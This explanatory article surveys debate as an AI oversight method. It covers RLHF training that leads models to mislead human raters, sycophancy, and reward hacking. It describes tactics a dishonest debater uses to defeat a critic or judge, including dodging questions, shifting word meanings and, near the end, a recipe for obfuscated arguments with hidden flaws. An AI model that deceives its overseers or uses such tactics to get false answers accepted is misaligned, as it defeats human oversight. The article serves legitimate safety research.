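# AI safety via debate: can a rival model limit the false arguments a deceptive model gets accepted?

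## What debate is and what problem it addresses

Debate is a method for training AI models in which two of them argue over a question in front of a judge, and only the winner earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way to supervise models that know more or reason better than their overseers. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, usually cannot check the answer unaided. Debate is meant to make this unnecessary by giving each debater an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

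Debate is a proposal for addressing the problem of scalable oversight. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses this term for the difficulty of rewarding an AI system correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what it does.

### When approval stops tracking truth

Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's ratings or from a second model trained to predict them.

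The algorithm receives only the rater's approval, though, which may not match the truth. This hardly matters when the rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one, as is the case for many tasks. A person can label a photograph without help, and can recognise a simulated robot's backflip despite being unable to make the robot do one. Irving and colleagues were worried about harder tasks, where a person reads an answer along with its explanation and still misses the flaw. On such tasks a convincing wrong answer gets as much approval as a right one. A deceptive model, meaning one that argues for an answer it has the information to recognise as false or harmful, then loses no approval by doing so.

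Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this gap with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train small language models, weak by 2026 standards, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Both tasks had known right answers. People then evaluated outputs from before and after the training. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage in front of them. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

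Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in every setting, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues also computed a more informative measure, the false acceptance rate, which is how often a judge approves a wrong answer. They measured it on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
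|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the trained models made up statistics that evaluators found persuasive, and they stopped contradicting themselves when arguing for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students thought to run but sometimes failed more of the benchmark's own tests than before training.

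Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give reasons to treat these figures with caution in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average passage is about 5,000 tokens long. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. They also found that the reward model never saw the passage. When they fixed these faults and reran one of the three settings with a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The programming results seem less affected, since truncation affected only about a third of the problems.

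Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. Even so, the reward in the reading task carried almost no information about which answer was correct. The experiment fairly represents a judge who can't reliably assess the answers, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF puts raters in that position.

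The same gap has appeared elsewhere. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that, after RLHF, earned the top rating on more than 80% of its responses but also produced more empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

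The problem remains when an AI judge replaces the person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model had no opponent, its scores from the judge kept rising while its share of correct answers fell.

### The rules of the 2018 game

Irving and colleagues began from the thought that a system able to answer questions could also learn to point out flaws in answers. But a supposed flaw may be bogus, and then somebody has to point that out, and the objection to the objection may be bogus as well. Debate lets this run until the judge can see who is right. The simplest version has five steps:

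1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which model wins.
5. Each model's reward depends only on winning, so that one model's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both appear honest. They rejected this because the judge has no independent test of honesty, so the two models could settle on consistent lies and both collect the reward. In a zero-sum game, a debater that helps its opponent's lie succeed lowers its own reward.

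Each model chooses its own answer at step 2, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the wrong side so that the researchers can count how often it wins.

The whole proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a model that gives a false answer gives its opponent a way to win, and the reward for lying disappears. Irving and colleagues present the claim as something to test in each setting, and do not claim to have shown it for people arguing in ordinary language. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that Irving and colleagues also intended the judge to rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Michael and colleagues relaxed that rule in their experiments with human debaters.

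The paper's worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge can't easily assess that answer alone, because they don't know what better places Alice left out. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge now leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The judge hadn't thought of that, and now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. That makes Bali possible again, and Bob wins unless Alice has a further reply.

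The verdict changed three times, and the judge might have felt sure at several points. Bali may have looked obviously right after Bob's opening, and Alaska after the passport objection. The debate therefore ends when one debater gives up, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

Alice also cannot change her answer. Under the rule of precommitment, each debater states its answer at the start and keeps to it. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should have lost immediately, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. Precommitment keeps the debate to a single line of argument. Instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches of Bali and the mild Alaskan summer, the debaters leave the judge to follow only the points on which they still disagree.

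The judge in this story doesn't look up how long an expedited passport takes. The judge believes Bob because Alice, who would have won by showing him wrong, let the statement stand. Michael and colleagues similarly describe the original approach as treating one debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. That inference depends on the opponent's knowledge and willingness to object. If Alice does not know the processing time, or knows it and keeps quiet, her silence is not evidence that Bob is right.

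### Debates for training and debates for answering

The purpose of the debate is to produce a reward for training, so once training is over, a user can ask the model a question and simply take its answer. Irving and colleagues note that the game can then stop after step 2, before either side has argued, although a model might still debate privately to strengthen its answer. By the usual reasoning in reinforcement learning, if answers that an opponent could refute kept losing in training, the model should have stopped giving them.

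OpenAI's post announcing the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, but warns that it does not guarantee that a model will hold to those goals when conditions change. In response to that weakness, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuing to train the model while it is in use.

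This kind of training needs more verdicts than people have time to give, so the 2018 proposal was to train another model to predict human judges' decisions and have it score most of the debates. The training also needs two debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot answer. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched by having copies of one model play both sides. Each side always faces an opponent near its own level, and any improvement in attack soon leads to an improvement in defence. Programs had learned to play Go at superhuman strength through self-play shortly before the debate paper appeared. Kenton and colleagues use self-play with a language model, which plays both the proposer, which gives an answer, and the critic, which attacks it, with different instructions for each role.

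Debate can also be used at the moment somebody needs an answer, without training the models as debaters. The judge reads the models' exchange before deciding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this use. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote both sides of each debate in three turns of up to 100 words, and people or weaker models judged the result.

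An experiment like that measures how judges react to debaters as they are now. It cannot measure how extended training to win would change the debaters, who might become sharper critics or learn tricks that work on the judge. Training runs can show those changes, but nearly all of them use an AI judge, so they provide little evidence about human judges.

Researchers also need a comparison without an opponent to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. The usual choice is consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which a single model argues for one answer, the judge may ask it questions, and no opponent rebuts it. Carro and colleagues use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where the rater also hears from only one model. But their consultant defends the true statement in one run and the false statement in another, so a judge who always believed it would be right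 exactly half the time. A model that picks its own answer is presumably right more often than that, so consultancy may make one-sided supervision look worse than it is.

### What has to hold for debate to work

Whether debate works depends on three questions: whether best play favours the truth, whether judges follow the better argument, and whether training produces good play. Buhl and colleagues separate these questions when they set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on a model trained by debate. They are right to, since success on one does not make up for failure on another.

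Mathematics can address whether best play favours the truth, because this is a question about the game itself. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If some equilibrium rewards a lie, training could settle there, and better training would only make that outcome more reliable.

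To study this, theorists replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough equivalent of "feasible". For example, nobody knows a generally fast way to find a choice of true and false for the variables of a long logical formula that makes the whole formula true, but checking a given choice is quick. A single model can therefore prove to a polynomial-time judge that such a choice exists by supplying it. Two opposed models with unlimited computing power can lead the same judge to correct verdicts on far harder questions, as long as both play perfectly. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Real models do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer little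 more than hope that nearly perfect play would also be honest.

Unlike an algorithm that always applies its rule correctly, a human judge also makes mistakes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias, and a debater can win by telling them what they want to hear. Some disputes also come down to a step the judge barely understands. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might or might not be able to check the inference's logical form. A judge can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). Irving and colleagues thought an honest "I don't know" from the debaters would be harmless and a successful lie potentially disastrous.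 Only experiments can establish how often people make these errors.

Even if the game and the judge are sound, debate can still fail in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for analysing the game between two debaters while largely ignoring that debate is a way of teaching a model. A proof that an honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that a learning algorithm will find it. Irving and colleagues had already described one way training can go wrong. Both models learn to be honest and, with no lies left to attack, lose the ability to attack them. Then one model goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping older versions of the model as opponents can break this cycle, but is not guaranteed to. Buhl and colleagues add a more deliberate failure, in which a model avoids certain strong counterarguments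 throughout training so that the training never reinforces them.

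## How a rival's replies reduce the arguments that can win

Let q be a question, x a proposer's argument for an answer, and y the critic's reply. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al.) models the judge as a function H, which returns 1 if the judge accepts the argument and 0 if not. With one speaker, x wins if H(q, x) = 1. With a critic, x wins only if H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y the critic could make, so x loses if even one possible reply would make the judge reject it.

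### Winning with and without a reply

An argument is an unopposed winner if it wins when there is no critic, and a survivor if it wins whatever the critic replies. If the critic may stay silent, and the judge then rules as if there were no critic, a survivor must also win against silence, so every survivor is an unopposed winner. Under this rule, adding a critic can only remove arguments from the winning set.

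Letting the proposer answer the objection with a rebuttal z loosens the restriction. The argument x now wins when, for every objection y, some z gives H(q, x, y, z) = 1. Arguments that had lost to an objection can become viable again, as Bali did in the holiday debate when Bob mentioned the expedited passport. If the proposer speaks again only to answer an objection, and may decline to, the rebuttal turn can only add arguments to the winning set, and any it adds would also have won unopposed.

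These definitions don't mention truth, and an invented example shows why that matters. A judge has to decide whether a house fire began in the kitchen or the garage, and the correct answer is the kitchen. Each row below is a separate debate, and the last three columns give the judge's verdict with one speaker, after the critic's best reply, and after a rebuttal.

| Argument | Critic's best reply | Rebuttal | One speaker | Reply | Rebuttal |
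|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: the charring is deepest there | Nothing that works | None needed | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Kitchen: a neighbour saw smoke at that window first | She can see only that window from her house | She was in the street, with every window in view | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Kitchen: beads of copper on the toaster wire suggest a short circuit | Any fire melts wire | Metallurgy that the judge can't follow | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
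| Kitchen: a heat-flow model points there | None needed | None | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Garage: it had petrol in it | The cans are still sealed and full | None | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Garage: its alarm went off first | The kitchen has no alarm | The alarm just outside the kitchen went off later | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Garage: its camera died before anyone saw smoke | None, because the critic doesn't know the camera's clock was slow | None needed | Accept | Accept | Accept |
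| Garage: the owner was in debt and kept matches there | Debt doesn't show where a fire began, but the judge is unmoved | None needed | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **False acceptances** | | | **4** | **2** | **3** |
| **False rejections** | | | **1** | **3** | **2** |

The critic's reply halves the false acceptances but triples the false rejections. With one speaker, the judge accepts seven arguments, three of them for the right answer. After the reply, the judge accepts only three, one of them for the right answer, so its acceptances are slightly less reliable. After the rebuttal, the judge again accepts one of the true arguments and one of the false ones.

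Counting rows also overstates how much the critic helps, because a trained proposer doesn't draw its arguments at random. A deceptive model needs only one false argument that survives, and it can use that one every time. Cutting the winning lies from four to two doesn't hinder it if it can find either of the two. Likewise, an honest model can win with the charring argument alone. In training, a proposer can be rewarded for an answer if even one argument for it survives. In this example, at least one survives for each answer, so a proposer could earn full reward for either.

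### What perfect debaters could settle

When the judge runs in polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computing power, a debate with more turns can settle a wider range of questions. In the table, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

| Format | Alice wins if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One speaker | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| One argument, one reply | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
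| Turns grow polynomially with the length of q | Some x₀ works for every x₁, given some x₂, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which best play in a debate gives the right answer. Their proof takes a few lines because a textbook theorem already expresses every such problem as an alternating chain of "for some" and "for every", which a debate can evaluate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time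 verifier to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

For example, a polynomial-time judge can check whether one number is prime, but it can't count the primes among all numbers of up to n binary digits by checking each one, because there are 2ⁿ of them. Even the best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of took roughly 2^(n/2) steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and Bob makes her account for it. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

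1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says four primes lie below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many.
2. Bob picks 8 to 15. Alice says one prime lies from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob picks 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. Alice says one lies in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15.
4. Bob picks 14 to 15. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is.
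5. Bob picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, though she can choose which. If she had said six and split it honestly at each step, Bob's choices would always have led to a number she was right about. The debate takes about 1,000 rounds for numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, and the judge still tests only one number for primality.

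The full justification for Alice's count is a tree that branches into halves, quarters and eighths, down to the individual numbers. The debate follows one path through it. The judge never examines the claim that four primes lie below 8, but can accept it because Bob wanted to win and would have challenged it if the error had been there. If a claim in the tree is false, at least one of the claims directly beneath it is also false, so a perfect critic can follow the false claims down to one the judge can check. If Alice beats such a critic, her total was right, even though the debate skipped most of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to judging two Go professionals by watching them play one game.

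Irving and colleagues argue that many long arguments are long only because they branch, and that a sequential argument can take the same form. If a simulated process has no randomness, Alice can give its state after n steps and after n/2, and Bob can say which half is wrong. For a single path to be enough, Bob must be able to win by defeating just one of Alice's points, which judges may find unnatural. In competitive debating, a side loses marks for leaving points unanswered, and a judge who has seen one weak point refuted may still believe a more emotional one. Cases built from many pieces of weak evidence are also difficult, since refuting one piece proves little. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that the critic can attack it only for overconfidence.

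In the fire example, a critic's silence left the judge's opinion unchanged, so a critic could only reduce the number of arguments that could win. Here the judge accepts a total that no careful person would take on Alice's word, because Bob failed to bring it down. This rule gives debate its extra power over a single speaker, but it also exposes the judge to a new kind of error. If Bob can't find the lie, the judge accepts something they would have refused from one speaker.

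The judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out every elementary step of the judge's computation and Bob names one step as wrong. The judge looks up only that step and the two values that feed into it, which takes about log₂ m + 3 bits for a computation of m steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any question debate can settle can be settled with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is closer to the minimum than to a typical figure, since the same formula gives about 63 bits if the judge's computation grows with the cube of the question's length. Both figures are negligible compared with the size of the task, but the debaters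 still have to write the whole transcript and, as in 2018, have unlimited computing power.

### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues note that the 2018 protocol works for debaters with unbounded computation, which real debaters don't have. When computation is limited, they write, a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument, meaning one that an equally strong opponent has no efficient way to refute.

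The theorem also assumes a judge who never errs and debaters who know exactly how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's rule from its verdicts, some of which may be wrong. For every constant d above 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus a smaller term. So a model that learns from a judge who errs 1% of the time can err much more often than the judge, and further debates may never close the gap. These are worst cases and don't measure how much damage a typical judge's errors do, but they show that a model won't always end up about as reliable as its judge.

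Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power is the right thing to model. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned and people haven't. Debate offers less protection in that case, because a judge can check a step of arithmetic but may have no way to check a fact. Irving and colleagues accepted a version of this limit, noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

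### Precommitment and the digit experiment

Precommitment adds a restriction that the definitions so far lack. The liar has to defend one falsehood against every honest argument, and can no longer pick whichever falsehood best answers each argument or switch to a different one if the debate takes another turn. The honest debater can therefore prepare against a single falsehood. Irving and colleagues write that declaring the claim in advance "cuts down the space of arguments that must be covered."

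"AI safety via debate" (2018) measured the effect of a rival's replies using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one bright pixel each, up to a total of four or six. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other against it. Neither could lie about a pixel, so the second debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

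Without precommitment, the liar won whenever the judge guessed a wrong digit. With precommitment, the liar named one wrong digit in advance, and the judge compared only that digit with the honest player's. Irving and colleagues tested all nine wrong digits this way and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
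|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The judge was more accurate with pixels chosen by opposed debaters than with random pixels, even without precommitment, but with four pixels most of the gain came from precommitment. A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' moves, trying 10,000 continuations each time with full access to the judge. The results therefore approximate best play against one particular judge and provide no evidence about whether trained models would learn to play that way.

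The lies that still worked with precommitment were concentrated on two digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The honest debater therefore couldn't refute "it's an 8" in the obvious way, by showing darkness where the 8's missing stroke should be.

They also tried a version with people, in which two debaters argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal only one pixel per game. Here the debaters could lie freely, but a debater who could still reveal a pixel and left a false claim about one unchallenged had in effect admitted the claim was true. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" against someone who knew how to play, although the games were informal and they published no counts.

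### When the truth has the advantage

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalized the pixel game. In their model, a world is a list of features, all known to the debaters, and each argument truthfully reveals one feature. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on the revealed features, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. After N rounds, 2N features have been revealed, and each debater does better the closer its own answer is to the judge's final belief and the further its opponent's answer is from it. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if best play leads only to correct answers.

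If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. The guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more feature, and the worst-case error is then as large as possible.

For example, two models might debate whether all 20 bolts in a bridge are sound, when in fact they are. The judge starts by giving each bolt an even chance of being sound. Over ten rounds, the honest debater reveals ten sound bolts, while the opponent talks only about the colour of the paint. Ten bolts remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that all 20 are sound at about one in a thousand, and the false answer wins even though everything the opponent said about the paint was true. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

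The failure depends on debaters being able to do nothing except reveal features. If the honest debater could say "all 20 bolts are sound, name one that isn't", the opponent would have to pick a bolt, and one check would settle the matter. The prime-counting debate relies on claims like this about whole ranges of numbers. Kovařík and Carey agree that high-level claims are probably critical to making debate work. Still, some true answers may need more explanation than a debate has room for. For those, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who argues successfully that the question can't be settled in the time available. The opponent can defeat that argument by settling the question. This reward needs careful balancing, because debate becomes useless if arguing that a question can't be settled always wins.

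Kovařík and Carey also conclude that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot. The digit experiment fits this well. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Precommitment shrank that gap from about 17 points to 3 and raised the honest debater's win rate in both positions.

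Debate works better in this model when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then shifts the judge's belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, and each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest points. The judge's remaining error comes from the evidence that neither side had time to present. A short debate can therefore mislead the judge when the wrong side has a few strong points and the right side has many weak ones.

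A judge may be able to choose rules that favor the side with more genuine evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who asks two economists, one for and one against the claim that raising the minimum wage helps productivity, for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8. Both can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples which side is right. But the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four beforehand, and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supplied economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the wrong side would win only about once in 500 times.

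This rule rewards having more evidence, even though the judge sees the same amount from each side. It works only if the judge can verify every example and the side that deserves to win has many more of them. Designing an error-free rule is also hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

### Can every flaw be explained to a person?

The judges in these models have limited time or computing power but otherwise reason correctly. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, instead starts from a judge whom the debaters can fool. For example, a judge who asks an AI for a short travelling salesman route might approve any route the AI describes as "democratic" without checking its length. A single speaker can then win approval just by using that word, so it no longer gives the judge the power of NP. Demski thinks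 the critic's purpose is to correct such errors, which uses up turns that could have gone to harder computations. Demski also finds it strange to ask a judge to believe large claims until somebody disproves them, which amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest.

Demski's argument for debate rests on an assumption he takes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that every sufficiently bad proposal has a flaw somebody could explain to a person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. The reasoning is that an outcome can hardly violate our values if nobody could make us see how. He admits that the assumption "isn't clearly true or false." A critic could also invent a defeater for a good proposal, so he adds a second assumption, that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own.

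In the earlier notation, this means that for every bad x there is some y with H(q, x, y) = 0. It guarantees nothing for good arguments, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to Demski in the comments. If a clever enough opponent can also find convincing replies to honest arguments, a debater has the same prospects whether or not it tells the truth, since anything it says can lose to some reply. Honesty might still be an equilibrium, but it can't be the only one. Demski accepted this. He had proposed taking two points from a debater whose argument is defeated and giving one to its opponent, so that beaten debaters would concede. Shah replied that a liar could then open with a falsehood, and the critic might concede at once for fear that the liar would convincingly answer even an honest objection.

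Debate needs some further condition to favour the truth. Shah's candidate is that chains of convincing objections run out before the debate ends, with the honest side having the last word. This would make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski proposes a weaker condition, that convincing attacks on true arguments may always exist but are harder to find than attacks on false ones. Training might then reach honesty first, but whether it did would depend on the training process and on how much harder those attacks are to find.

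### The two kinds of false argument that survive

A false argument can survive in two ways against a critic that is trying to win. First, the critic may be unable to find the flaw, even though pointing it out would have changed the judge's mind. This happened in the fire example, where the critic didn't know that the camera's clock was slow. Obfuscated arguments can also survive this way. Second, the critic may state the flaw and the judge may not accept it, as happened with the owner's debts. Even a sound reply then leaves H at 1, perhaps because the judge can't follow it or already believes the conclusion.

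Giving the critic more capability, more time or better access to the facts helps it find hidden flaws. But self-play strengthens the proposer just as much, and the proposer chooses where to hide the flaw. If the judge rejects a sound refutation, a more capable critic can help only by arguing it more persuasively, and a debater could use the same skill to talk the judge out of a true argument. Changing the judge or the rules is more promising in that case. For instance, letting the debaters reveal dark pixels might have stopped many of the false 8s.

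When a false argument wins a debate, researchers who already know the right answer can read the transcript to tell whether the critic or the judge failed. The critic failed if it raised no sound objection, and otherwise the judge did.

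## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. The debaters, who stood in for capable models, understood physics well, and the judges didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The target, according to *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

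The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

In the early debates, the two sides exchanged short messages. This format did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The team stopped making statistical comparisons and instead looked for tactics that let a dishonest debater win, then changed the rules to block each one. Its results are therefore mostly a list of tactics, with little evidence about how often each one succeeds.

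### Dodging the weak point

In the free exchanges, the dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from isolating the false step. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice's density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the opponent pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges struggled to track which questions were still unanswered, and the debaters often ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

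Barnes and colleagues replaced the free exchange with rounds, so a debater can no longer protect a false claim by changing the subject. In each round, both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four short claims each, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and this continues until neither debater contests an objection or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

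The team added further rules for other tactics, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list in their report of December 2020.

| Tactic | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Making claims that are each true but together suggest the wrong answer | The debaters can make "which answer do these claims support?" the subject of the next round |
| Returning to the same question again and again, so that the debate never reaches a point the judge can settle | Choosing the next subject costs a debater a little of its score |
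| Stating 99.99% confidence where 98% is correct, and so looking better 98% of the time | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

The stricter format also made it easier for a dishonest debater to decide later what a word had meant, because nobody could define their terms exactly in a 250-character argument.

For example, one debater argued that an iceberg sinks lower as the air inside it escapes, which increases its displacement and makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't raise the water, because the escaped air no longer takes up space. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would raise the water, but displacement doesn't increase. No single meaning makes both steps true, but the debater could defend either step by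 choosing the meaning that suited it. The judge couldn't just penalise vagueness, because the 250-character limit could make the honest debater vague too.

Barnes and colleagues' answer was cross-examination, which works as follows when the debaters are AI models:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Before choosing which claim to attack, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy knows nothing about the later debate, so it can't fit its answer to the attack.
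3. The opponent can ask several fresh copies the same question. The judge doesn't have to read these exchanges.
4. If the copies agree on a meaning, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning and quotes the answer to the judge.
5. If the copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the answer is the ice alone, they attack the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the answer is both, they point out that the air doesn't sink lower, because it escapes. Cross-examination in effect extends precommitment from a debater's answer to all the details of its argument.

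People can't be copied, so the human debaters needed substitutes for copies. In one version, they went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side, which required good faith. In another, a teammate answered the question after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. Each debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but surprise its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, so training might never converge.

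### Building an argument with a hidden error

Cross-examination makes a liar commit to a definite argument, but the honest debater still has to find the false step in it. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, had this problem while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets had to reach the same distance, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules an argument that the opponent can't fault counts as correct.

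Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct a long argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument contains only a few false steps among too many to check. Cross-examination can't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know which steps are false either.

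They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some other claim A, which nobody in the debate can settle and which is about 50% likely to be true, and then asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two assertions must be wrong. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, because the second then leads from something true to something false. Nobody can say which is wrong without knowing whether A is true.

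The debater can split each of the two assertions again. To defend the first, A, they pick another uncertain claim B and assert "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". They split the other original assertion the same way, using a third uncertain claim. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is wrong.

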